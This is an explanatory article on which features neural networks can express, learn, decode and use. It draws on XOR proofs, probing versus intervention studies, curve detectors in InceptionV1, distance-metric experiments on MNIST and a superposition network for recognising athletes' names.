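# Which features neural networks learn, and which they can easily represent

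## What it means to represent a feature, to learn it and to use it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A training procedure works through examples to set the network's many adjustable values, called weights. Nobody specifies the intermediate steps of the calculation, so researchers study trained networks to try to find out which properties of the input those steps compute. They call these properties features. A feature might be that an image contains a curve, or that a word is a person's name.

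The word "feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a large enough network will reliably devote a neuron. The paper tentatively uses the third. That definition is awkward for studying why networks learn the features they do, because it counts a property as a feature only if large enough networks reliably learn it. In a broader sense, a feature is a property of the input that a network could compute or store, whether or not any network does.

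A network's architecture, meaning its units and how they connect, makes some features easy to compute and others hard. We need a few concepts to judge whether training will therefore produce the easy ones.

### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias. The weighted sum is the dot product of the input vector x and the weight vector w. It equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between them, so among inputs of equal length it is largest for the one that points the same way as the weights. (Hence the habit of reading a weight vector as a template that the neuron matches against its input.) An activation function then acts on the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and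 turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output, its activation, is therefore

ReLU(w · x + b) = max(0, w · x + b).

A layer is a set of neurons that take the same input. Their activations form a vector, which is the input to the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Without the ReLU, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can, since a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

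A feature can correspond to a direction in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. The dot product of the activations with a vector along that direction gives the strength of the feature. The direction may line up with a single neuron or involve many. In both cases, a neuron in the next layer can detect the feature in one step if its weights point along that direction.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of rates at which it changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step against the gradient and repeats:

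new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

David Chiang's lecture notes *Perceptrons* (2024) give an example small enough to work by hand. A neuron with two weights and no bias has to produce a negative sum for the point (1, 1) and a positive one for (2, 1). With his choice of loss, each step adds a misjudged input to the weights if its sum should have been positive, and subtracts it if not. The weights start at (0, 0), move to (−1, −1) and then (1, 0), and reach (2, −3) after thirteen corrections in all. The sums are then −1 for the first point and +1 for the second.

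Novikoff proved in 1962 that, for a single neuron, this procedure always finds weights that separate the two classes of examples if such weights exist. If some weights separate them with a margin γ, and no input is longer than R, the procedure makes at most R²/γ² corrections. This guarantee doesn't carry over to networks with hidden layers, because their loss is non-convex. It can have many local minima, and where gradient descent ends up depends on where it starts.

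### One neuron computes AND but not XOR

A single ReLU neuron can compute the feature "both bits are 1" (AND) from two input bits, each 0 or 1. With both weights 1 and bias −1, the sums for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the ReLU turns them into 0, 0, 0 and 1.

A single neuron cannot represent the feature "exactly one of two bits is 1" (exclusive or, XOR), as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. The teaching chapter *The XOR Problem* gives a short algebraic proof. Suppose the neuron outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0 and no otherwise. It must output no for (0,0), so b < 0. It must output yes for (1,0) and (0,1), so w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b > 0. But the neuron must output no for (1,1), which requires w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. No weights meet all four conditions, so longer training cannot help. Of the sixteen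 yes/no functions of two bits, a single neuron can represent all except XOR and its negation.

One hidden layer of two neurons is enough. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* of their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), give these weights:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | output = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
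| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h₁ counts the ones, h₂ is the AND neuron again, and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. A person set these weights by hand. The three authors add that gradient descent would usually not arrive at such clean whole numbers, because other weights work equally well.

### Four claims about a feature

A sentence like "networks represent XOR" can mean any of four things.

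- The feature is expressible: some setting of the network's weights computes it. Writing such weights down proves the claim.
- The feature is learnable: the usual training procedure finds such a setting with realistic data and time.
- The feature is decodable: a separately trained reader can recover it from the activations of the trained network.
- The feature is used: changing it inside the network changes the output in the way the feature predicts.

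A feature that a trained network uses must be expressible. The reverse inference fails at every step.

The best-known theorems in this area concern only expressibility. The universal approximation theorems, published in 1989 by Cybenko and by Hornik and colleagues, show that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, given enough neurons. For a yes/no function of bits, such a network can have one hidden neuron for each input pattern that should get a yes. The neuron has weight 1 on each bit that is 1 in the pattern, weight −1 on each bit that is 0, and a bias of one minus the number of ones. It outputs 1 on its own pattern and 0 on every other, and the output adds up the hidden neurons, so the network works as a lookup table. With 30 bits there are about a billion patterns, so the hidden layer may need hundreds of millions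 of neurons. As Chiang remarks in *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024), the theorem gives no bound on the width.

Later work does specify network sizes. In *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2026) constructs ReLU networks of stated width whose outputs form shapes with any chosen number of holes, but the construction sets the weights without training. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville note that even when a network is large enough to represent a function, training may not find the right weights, or may settle on a different function that fits the training examples but is wrong on other inputs.

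A triangle wave, a zigzag with many teeth, is an extreme example of the first kind of failure. A deep network can produce it with few neurons, because each layer can fold the input range in half and so double the number of teeth, while a shallow network needs exponentially many. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) that gradient descent cannot learn this function, even on a deep network that can represent it perfectly. They also proved more generally that, with evenly spread inputs and standard starting weights, gradient descent on deep networks fails on any class of functions that three-layer networks cannot approximate even slightly better than a trivial guess. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses parity, the XOR of many bits, to show that gradient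 descent cannot, in polynomially many steps, learn every function that fairly narrow ReLU networks can express.

The parity argument is a worst-case result, showing that gradient descent fails to learn some functions that a network can express. Most expressible functions might still be learnable. The theorem of Malach and colleagues shows that a function can be learned only if a shallow network can roughly represent it, but not that this kind of easy representation is sufficient for learning.

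### Reading a feature out, and testing whether the network uses it

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to predict a feature from a network's activations while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, even a very simple classifier can decode the feature. An intervention is an edit that researchers make to activations or weights to see what the output depends on.

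The XOR network shows why both are necessary. Its hidden layer gives (0,1) and (1,0) identical activations, so no probe can recover the first bit. If we add a third hidden neuron that copies x₁ and has an outgoing weight of zero, a probe can recover the first bit perfectly, but changing that neuron never affects the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make the same argument formally in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes the problem to the method itself. Researchers train the probe separately from the original network and on a different task, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe found. He also cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models tended to use the properties that were easier to extract, so decodability is some evidence of use. But this evidence is weak, because activations can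 also hold what the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as "leftover" information from earlier processing.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the stronger test with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose some group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. The network outputs 6 for the input (1, 2, 3). If, during that run, we replace the group's activations with those from a run on (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it is, and the prediction holds for other pairs of inputs, the network stores the partial sum in those neurons and uses it.

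The two kinds of evidence also conflict in trained networks. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid. The network keeps a separate activation vector for each patch of the image. In the last layers, probes decoded the total count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors between images did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but copying a single shape's vector from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. This middle-layer result is harder to interpret, because the copy replaces a whole vector and so shows only that something in the vector matters, not necessarily the count. In an example with three shapes, the same operation raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

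The size of the gap depends partly on the probe. Sampling noise gives even unused directions a slight correlation with the feature, and a probe trained without a penalty on large weights can pick up that correlation. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes trained with such a penalty found directions close to those found by optimising for the effect of interventions. A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it has found a direction the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting the internal features that mattered to both probe and model flipped the model's output substantially more than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

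### What "easy to represent" can mean

In the comparison of AND with XOR, a feature was easy to represent if a network could compute it with few neurons or few layers. These two criteria can give different answers, as the triangle wave shows.

A network's simplicity can also be judged by the size of its weights, which may favor a different design than counting neurons does. A single neuron can compute whether one 20-bit number is larger than another if its weights double from each bit to the next, which makes the weight on the top bit 524,288 times the weight on the bottom one. A network that compares the numbers bit by bit through many layers needs far more neurons, but all its weights can be small.

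Another measure of how easily a network represents a feature is how often random weights compute it. Suppose a single neuron takes two bits as input and outputs yes when their weighted sum plus a bias is positive. If the two weights and the bias are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the neuron computes OR ("at least one bit is 1") in 1 of 24 draws, or about 4.2%, AND in about 1.5%, and XOR in none. AND and OR each need only one neuron, but random weights compute OR almost three times as often. If the bits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the two are equally frequent, because flipping the sign of the bias then turns one feature into the other. This measure therefore depends on how the input is encoded as well as on the network. It is plausibly connected to training, which starts from random weights, but how often random weights compute a feature does not determine whether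 gradient descent ends up computing it.

The question is whether we should expect training to produce a feature because a network can easily represent it, in any of these senses. Several lines of research help to answer this. Researchers can compare the weights a person would write with those that training found in curve detectors, digit classifiers and a network that recognises names. Experiments on a network trained on the board game Othello test whether decodable features lie along directions that the network uses. Work on parity examines the gap between what a network can express and what it can learn. Modular addition and regression from examples in a prompt can each be solved by several algorithms that a network can express, so researchers can study which one training picks. Other experiments place an easy and a hard feature in the same data, or compare two networks that draw the same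 picture but came from different search procedures. Untrained networks serve as a control for all this work, since a feature that a probe can read from random weights is no evidence of learning.

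## Neurons as templates: curve detectors and handwritten digits

A neuron's weights can serve as a template, with the dot product as the score for each input. Elhage and colleagues use this to argue that networks will tend to represent features in a particular way. Their claim, the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks store features as directions in activation space. If two features have the directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activations are

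x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

The features may be complicated functions of an image or a sentence, but the activations have to be a linear function of the features' strengths.

### Why linear representations might be natural

One reason to expect linear representations is that they are "the natural outputs of obvious algorithms a layer might implement", such as template matching. If a neuron's weights form a template, its activation rises as the input matches the template better, so the position along that neuron's axis in activation space represents the strength of the feature.

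Linear representations are also easy for later layers to use. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can read it in one step, whereas a feature stored as the XOR of two neurons takes an extra layer to read. Elhage and colleagues accept that a network can store features non-linearly and retrieve them over several layers, but their intuition is that this is generally inefficient.

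Their last reason is statistical efficiency, meaning how much a network can learn from a given amount of data. Suppose images contain ten colors and ten shapes. If each has its own direction, twenty directions cover all hundred combinations. If the color directions are also perpendicular to the circle direction, a later neuron that learned to detect circles from blue examples will respond to red circles too. A network that stored every combination separately would need examples of all hundred.

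Most of these premises are about the architecture. Layers consist mainly of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can match a template or read off a direction. The point about efficiency also depends on the data, since separate directions help only if colors and shapes occur in many combinations. Template matching may be obvious to a person setting a neuron's weights by hand, but gradient descent sets the weights of a trained network, so the argument also requires that it find weights that match templates or read off directions.

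Calculus partly fills this gap. The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weights is a multiple of the neuron's input x:

gradient for w = (rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's sum) × x.

Each step of plain gradient descent therefore changes the weights by adding or subtracting multiples of the inputs. The final weights are the starting weights plus a weighted sum of the training inputs. An input's coefficient in that sum is positive if training pushed the neuron's own sum up on that input, and negative if it pushed it down.

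Such a mixture need not look like the thing the neuron detects. In Chiang's example of a neuron that must accept the point (2, 1) and reject (1, 1), training ended at the weights (2, −3), which are at 83 degrees to the accepted point, almost perpendicular. The weights separate the two points correctly but don't resemble the accepted point. So the calculus makes template-like weights plausible but doesn't guarantee them, and only inspecting trained networks can show how often they occur.

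### A dot product is not yet a similarity

The claim that a neuron fires more as the match improves also needs a qualification. Take the template (1, 1) and two inputs:

| Input | Length | Dot product with (1, 1) | Cosine of the angle | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.71 | 2.24 |

The input (1, 1) matches the template perfectly, but (3, 0) scores higher because it is longer. Higher contrast in an image has the same effect, so a high-contrast pattern that fits the template badly can score higher than a faint one that fits well.

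Normalizing each input by dividing it by its length solves this problem. The scores become 1.41 for (1, 1) and 1 for (3, 0), so the order now follows the angle. Another common kind of normalization subtracts the average brightness of the whole dataset from every pixel and divides by the dataset's standard deviation. After that, a digit in thick strokes and a digit in thin strokes still have different lengths.

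The bias alone can't correct the order, because it adds the same number to both scores. Any bias negative enough to silence the neuron on (3, 0) also silences it on (1, 1). Once the inputs have equal length, the bias sets how closely an input must match the template for the neuron to fire. With a bias of −1.2, the neuron fires only for inputs within about 32 degrees of the template.

Biases do more when several templates compete for one input. Expanding the squared distance between an input x and a template w gives

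w · x − ½|w|² = ½|x|² − ½|x − w|².

The term ½|x|² is the same for every template, so if each neuron has the bias −½|w|², the neuron whose template is nearest to the input has the largest sum. Consider the templates (1, 1) and (3, 0). Without biases, the input (1, 1) scores 2 on its own template and 3 on the other. With the biases −1 and −4.5, the scores become 1 and −1.5. A layer of ordinary neurons can therefore identify the nearest template by the largest sum, which matters for the dispute about digits below.

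### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The best evidence that training produces template matchers comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained only to label photographs correctly. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined ten neurons in an early layer, 3b, each of which responds to curves at a particular orientation. They write that these detectors "fell out of gradient descent".

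InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position in the image. The team studied one neuron, 3b:379, most closely. It fires in 11% of cases, and its average sum before the ReLU is about −200. Images that excite it strongly contain curves close to its preferred orientation, and images that excite it weakly contain flatter or badly aligned curves. The most negative sums come from curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation.

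The neuron responds to the curves in the images that excite it most, even though many of those images show clocks. The researchers checked this by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which gives its exact contribution to the curve neuron's sum. Cammarata also labeled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Images he labeled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation over the dataset. Some of the other images contained subtle curves that he had missed.

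Most of the images he labeled as curves made the neuron fire only weakly or not at all. The team attributes this at least partly to labeling errors and the rarity of clear curves. A weak response is therefore poor evidence that an image has no curve, even though a strong response is good evidence that it has one.

Natural photographs don't come with measurements of curvature, so the team also drew curves, varying their orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The curve's color and whether it was filled in made little difference. The team also drew angles to test whether any bent shape would excite the neuron. Angles excited it most when they came closest to the preferred curve, and rounding off the corner increased the response. Straight edges in a narrow range of orientations partially excited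 it, as one would expect if an edge is a curve of infinite radius.

A tuning curve, a tool from neuroscience, plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. The researchers rotated images that excited one detector. Its response fell along a bell-shaped curve, and as it weakened, the detector for the next orientation began to fire. The ten neurons together cover most orientations, and other neurons that each respond to curves in two orientations help fill the gaps. Template matching should produce this kind of gradual decline as the match gets worse. But the response isn't perfectly smooth, since changes to the drawings that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

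The weights are also evidence for this mechanism. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the weights connecting a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to one of the detectors in 3b. These weights form a five-by-five grid, one for each relative position, and the positive ones trace out a curve. At each point along that curve, a small piece of curve at the right angle adds to the later neuron's activation. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at those positions. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one 3b detector to the next.

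So the neuron matches a template made of features from the previous layer, not pixels. This helps explain how it can tolerate changes in color and brightness. A template of pixels could not, since its dot product with the image would change with the contrast.

As a more demanding test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, wrote a replacement for the trained curve detectors by hand. One of them filled in about 50,000 weights in an empty network, following the algorithm the team had inferred and without looking at the original weights. The algorithm builds lines from edges, and curves from lines and smaller curves. The hand-written neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to color and texture.

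That result shows that a network can detect curves with templates, and it is strong evidence that the team understood what InceptionV1 computes on such drawings. Matching responses don't show how much the network's classifications depend on these neurons. To investigate that, Olah and colleagues trace the neurons' outgoing connections, which lead to detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Those are sensible uses for a curve detector, but tracing connections gives weaker evidence of use than editing the activations and seeing whether the labels change.

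### How far the curve detectors support the argument

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, three image classifiers with different architectures, so the detectors are probably not an accident of one training run. Features that are easy to build from the layer below and useful for recognizing objects seem to recur, though the researchers call their evidence for this anecdotal. But all these networks learned from photographs, which contain many curves, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the data.

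Other neurons in InceptionV1 suggest that ease of representation is a poorer guide to what a network learns. The network recognizes dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other before a later layer combines them. A neuron that adds up eyes, fur and snout wherever they are would be much simpler. Olah and colleagues expected something like that and were somewhat surprised that gradient descent found the more elaborate circuit. Presumably the position of the parts helps to tell animals apart, and the simpler design discards that information.

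Too many features are easy to represent for ease alone to also predict which ones a network will learn. The same network has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that helps detect an object's edge against a blurred background. The researchers had not anticipated these neurons and were confused by them at first. The neurons seemed simple only in retrospect.

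A neuron's weights may also combine several templates. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Elsewhere in the network, one layer contains a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues explain this as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A feature stored this way may still have its own direction, but no single neuron's activation measures how well the input matches it.

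Curve detectors in many models respond a little to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. *Curve Detectors* considers several explanations without clearly favoring any. One is that real curves often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock. Another is that the response is a by-product of a convenient way to wire up the detector, in which case the network learned this part of the feature only because it was easy.

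### The opposite reading: a small activation marks a match

Everything so far assumes that a large activation means "present". Alan Oursland argues that networks work the other way round and that a small activation marks a match. His theory, set out in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (Oursland, 2024), starts from a standard statistical measure of how far a point lies from the center of a cluster. The Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation for less in directions in which the cluster is widely spread. Along one such direction v, with center μ and variance λ, the deviation is

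|v · (x − μ)| / √λ = |w · x + b|, where w = v/√λ and b = −v · μ/√λ.

The right-hand side is a neuron whose activation function is the absolute value. Its output is zero at the center of the cluster and grows with distance from it.

For our earlier template, (1, 1), the neuron |x₁ + x₂ − 2| outputs 0. For (3, 0) it outputs 1, so the better match gets the lower number. It also outputs 0 for (2, 0), because a single neuron measures distance from a line, not a point. Adding a second neuron, |x₁ − x₂|, fixes this because (1, 1) is the only input for which both neurons output 0. Networks can express such neurons as easily as ordinary template matchers, and networks that recognize names contain neurons that output 0 for a match. Whether training favors them has to be tested empirically.

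Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, tested this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. He trained networks with one hidden layer, using either the ReLU or the absolute value, and repeated each experiment 20 times. After training, he altered the sums in the hidden layer before the activation function. If a large activation carries the information ("intensity"), he reasoned, then scaling the sums or capping them should do damage. If the distance from zero carries it, a small shift should. These are some of the accuracies, which he measured on the training images:

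| Change to the hidden units | ReLU network | Absolute-value network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 99.99% |
| Scaled to 1000% | 98.3% | 99.99% |
| Scaled to 10% | 98.1% | 99.98% |
| Scaled to 1% | 75.3% | 94.8% |
| Capped at 50% of the maximum | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Capped at 10% of the maximum | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| Shifted by −5% of the range | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Shifted by −25% of the range | 90.2% | 49.0% |
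| Shifted by +25% of the range | 81.6% | 23.4% |

Scaling anywhere between 10% and 200% left accuracy almost unchanged, while the absolute-value network fell below 99% once the shift reached 2% in either direction. Oursland concludes that both networks rely mainly on distances. (For the ReLU network, the contrast is milder than his wording suggests, since a shift of 5% costs it less than one percentage point.)

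### What the digit experiments can decide

The scaling result would look the same under either theory. For any positive factor s, ReLU(sz) = s ReLU(z) and |sz| = s|z|. Scaling every hidden unit by s therefore multiplies each output score by s, apart from the output's bias, which stays fixed. The network answers with the highest-scoring digit, and multiplying all the scores by s doesn't change which is highest.

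Only the biases can change the answer, and they do so when s is very small. Suppose two digits get 5 and 4 from the hidden layer and have biases of 0 and 0.2. At the normal scale the scores are 5 and 4.2, and at 1000% they are 50 and 40.2. At 1% they are 0.05 and 0.24, and the answer flips. This would explain both the robustness up to 1000% and the sharp drop at 1%. Oursland considered whether normalization in the loss function might hide the effect of scaling, but set this explanation aside because it didn't account for the drop.

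Sensitivity to shifts doesn't separate the theories either, since neurons that use large numbers to signal a match are also sensitive to them. The normalized template matcher with a bias of −1.2, for example, fires within 32 degrees of its template. Raising the bias to −0.9, a shift of about a tenth of the range of its sum, makes it fire within 50 degrees. Shifting all the units in a layer changes each of the ten output scores by an amount that is roughly the same for every image, which favors some digits regardless of what the image shows. Oursland also expressed shifts as a share of each unit's full range, which depends on its most extreme inputs. If a unit's typical activation is a twentieth of its maximum, a 5% shift is just as large.

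Capping is more informative because it erases the differences among large activations instead of preserving their proportions. A cap at half the maximum did little harm, which suggests that the top half of the range matters little or that few activations reach it. With a cap at a tenth of the maximum, the absolute-value network lost 29 percentage points. The network evidently relies on differences well away from zero, even though the distance theory is most natural for this architecture.

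The reported significance tests don't help settle any of this, because the tables on capping and shifting list even the unaltered network as significantly different from the baseline.

A deeper problem is that almost any result can be made to fit the theory. Oursland suggests that a unit with a high output for the digit 7 might be measuring how far the image is from every other digit, in which case a large activation is also a distance. He admits that he can't rule out the intensity interpretation, because intensity has no accepted definition. In a published peer review, *Review of: "Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics"*, Valle (2025) replies that the definition of the distance metric and its relation to the three alterations are also unclear. He also found that the paper's equation implies 784 hidden units while the code has 128, and that the paper gives two different formulas for the scale.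 He cautions that results from a single hidden layer may not carry over to modern architectures.

Oursland (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, then used a better design that forces the output layer to use one convention or the other. The loss always requires the correct digit to have the highest final score. A second ReLU on the outputs makes them non-negative, so the correct digit has to produce a large activation. If a minus sign follows that ReLU, the correct digit has to produce the smallest activation. He also built both versions with the absolute value, and trained each network 20 times.

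| Network | Correct digit needs | Test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (control) | the highest score | 96.6% | 0.2 |
| ReLU2 | a large activation | 56.3% | 19.3 |
| ReLU2-Neg | a small activation | 96.5% | 0.2 |
| Absolute value (control) | the highest score | 95.9% | 0.2 |
| Abs2 | a large activation | 96.0% | 0.2 |
| Abs2-Neg | a small activation | 92.3% | 2.1 |

(The paper gives these figures once for 5,000 passes through the data and again for 50,000, and its discussion has lower ones, such as 47.2% for ReLU2. The pattern is the same throughout.)

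The distance theory predicts that the two networks with small activations for the correct digit should do better. With ReLU, they did far better. But ReLU2 also has a more ordinary defect, which is that many of its output units die. Each unit should have a low output on nine tenths of the images, so training mostly pushes its sum down. If the sum becomes negative for every image, the ReLU outputs zero, the gradient is zero too, and the unit can't recover. Oursland found that 33% of the output units in ReLU2 never fired and that 53.5% fired on fewer than 5% of images. The network can predict a digit whose unit is dead only if all the other outputs are zero as well. With a third of the digits affected, accuracy can hardly exceed 67%, and rarely active units would lower it further. In ReLU2-Neg, the same imbalance pushes the sums up, which keeps the units active.

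Oursland describes this collapse but takes it as a sign that ReLU networks have a natural bias towards distances. The absolute-value networks provide a control, because their units can't die in this way. Among these, the network that needed large activations did as well as the ordinary one, and the network that needed small activations did worse. Small activations therefore had an advantage only in the networks whose units could die.

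He explains the reversal geometrically. A unit in Abs2-Neg has to be near zero for its own digit, and he suspects that each digit has one best central point, which a flat boundary can't single out. A unit in Abs2 can be near zero for various combinations of the other nine digits, so training has more options. To test the idea, he built an output layer that directly computes the distance from a learned central point. Networks with this layer reached between 97.3% and 97.6% accuracy, though some of the gain may come from having two adjustable numbers per input instead of a single weight. Accuracy was practically the same whether a small or a large distance had to mark the correct digit. The absolute-value networks reached 97.6% in both cases, and the ReLU networks reached 97.3% with small distances and 97.4% with large ones. Explicit distance units may be a good design for this task, but this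 result isn't evidence that training tends to produce small activations for a match.

These constraints also apply only to the output layer, where the loss determines what a score means. A hidden unit can use either convention, and we can check which one directly by looking at the inputs that bring its sum close to zero. For the curve neuron 3b:379, most of those images contained straight lines or no arcs, and some contained curves about 45 degrees off the neuron's preferred orientation. After the ReLU, its output is exactly zero in 89% of cases, so if zero marked a match, the neuron would match at least that share of its inputs.

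## Recognising names: a hand-built network and a trained one

Some trained neurons output zero for a match, unlike the curve neurons in InceptionV1. This happened in a small experiment on names described in *Computation in Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong by two researchers who give only their first names, Rick and Kyle. They wrote one network's weights by hand, trained another network of the same size on the same task, and compared the two.

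The task is to recognize eight famous athletes, including Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning, Lionel Messi and Michael Jordan. The network is given one of the athletes' first names and one of their last names. Each of the sixteen names has its own input, which is 1 if the name is present and 0 if not. The network should output "famous" for the eight true pairs and "not famous" for the other 56 combinations, such as Peyton Ruth.

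### Six neurons for eight athletes

The obvious solution is to use one AND neuron per athlete, which takes eight neurons for eight athletes. For example, ReLU(Peyton + Manning − 1), where each name stands for its input value, outputs 1 only for Peyton Manning.

Rick and Kyle's hand-built network manages with six, because each neuron covers four athletes. The first neuron is

ReLU(Babe + Serena + Peyton + Lionel + Ruth + Williams + Manning + Messi − 1).

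The neuron outputs 1 whenever both names belong to its group of four. This is right for Peyton Manning but wrong for Peyton Ruth, so the other neurons have to correct the mistake.

They can do this because the groups follow a binary code. Each athlete has a three-bit label, such as 111 for Babe Ruth, 101 for Peyton Manning and 000 for Michael Jordan. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 cover the athletes whose first, second or third bit is 1, and neurons 4, 5 and 6 cover those whose corresponding bit is 0. The number of neurons that fire is the number of bits on which the labels of the first name and the last name agree. The output adds the six activations and a bias of −2.5, and a positive score means "famous".

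| Input | Labels | Neurons that fire | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 101, 101 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 101, 111 | 1, 3 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | 111, 000 | none | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 |

Every true pair scores 0.5. Of the 56 false combinations, 24 score −0.5, another 24 score −1.5 and the remaining 8 score −2.5.

### Why the number of neurons grows so slowly

The layer is an example of superposition because it represents eight features (such as "this is Peyton Manning") in six dimensions. Peyton Manning's activations are (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and Babe Ruth's are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The cosine between these directions is 2/3, so they are far from perpendicular. The overlap does no harm because the input never contains more than one pair of names, and the bias of −2.5 filters out partial matches. Superposition generally relies on sparsity, which means that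 only a few features are present at once.

Besides storing features, the network computes eight ANDs with six ReLUs, and a later neuron could read off any one of the ANDs. For instance, the activations of neurons 1, 3 and 5 add up to 3 only for Peyton Manning. Researchers call this computation in superposition, which means that a layer computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons.

With k bits, the design can label 2^k athletes, using two neurons per bit and a bias of −(k − 0.5). Four athletes need four neurons, which saves nothing, but 64 athletes need only 12 and about a million need only 40.

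The number of weights doesn't stay small, however, because every name connects to every neuron. The network has 96 first-layer weights for eight athletes and 1,536 for 64. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. For a broad class of problems that includes pairwise ANDs, computing m features takes at least on the order of m log m parameters and √(m log m) neurons. The second bound doesn't rule out the name network's logarithmic growth in neurons, because that network has a separate input for every name, which gives each neuron many weights. In the middle of a larger network, a layer of n neurons that reads from another layer of n neurons has only n² weights, so n must be at least on the order of √(m log m) for the layer to have enough weights.

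### The solution that training found

Rick and Kyle then trained a network with six neurons, expecting it to have little room for anything but their design. A couple of its neurons worked as designed, each firing when both names came from its group and raising the "famous" score. The others formed pairs that lowered the score for false combinations.

In such a pair of neurons, each first name has its own weight, and the matching last name has the opposite weight. For example, Babe could have +1 and Ruth −1, while Peyton has +2 and Manning −2. One neuron applies the ReLU to the sum s of the two weights, and the other applies it to −s.

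| Input | s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(−s) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | not famous |
| Peyton Manning | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | famous |
| Babe Manning | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | 1 | not famous |

When the names form a true pair, they cancel and neither neuron fires. Otherwise, exactly one of the two fires. Together the neurons output |s|, like the absolute-value units that Oursland studied, so an output of zero indicates a true pair.

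Rick and Kyle realized that two such neurons could solve the whole task, and built a second network by hand to confirm it. In principle, two neurons are enough for any number of pairs, as long as no name occurs in more than one. Shared names cause errors when they form a chain. If the list contains Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and DeAndre Jordan, then Jordan and Phelps must have the same weight, so the network will also accept DeAndre Phelps.

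This solution is easier to represent when measured by the number of neurons, but not by the size of the weights. The first design uses only the weights 0 and 1, however long the list is. With cancelling names, 64 pairs whose weights are at least 1 apart need some weights of 31.5 or more, and a 10% error in one of those is larger than the gap to the next weight. Even on the small task, random noise of about 10% of each parameter's size reduced accuracy, though further training restored it.

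The two neurons also discard the person's identity. Every true pair produces the same activations, (0, 0), so no later layer could use them to look up Peyton Manning's sport. The first design keeps that information, so the post suggests that networks which need it may rely on that design. The post hasn't yet identified a trained network that uses the first design alone.
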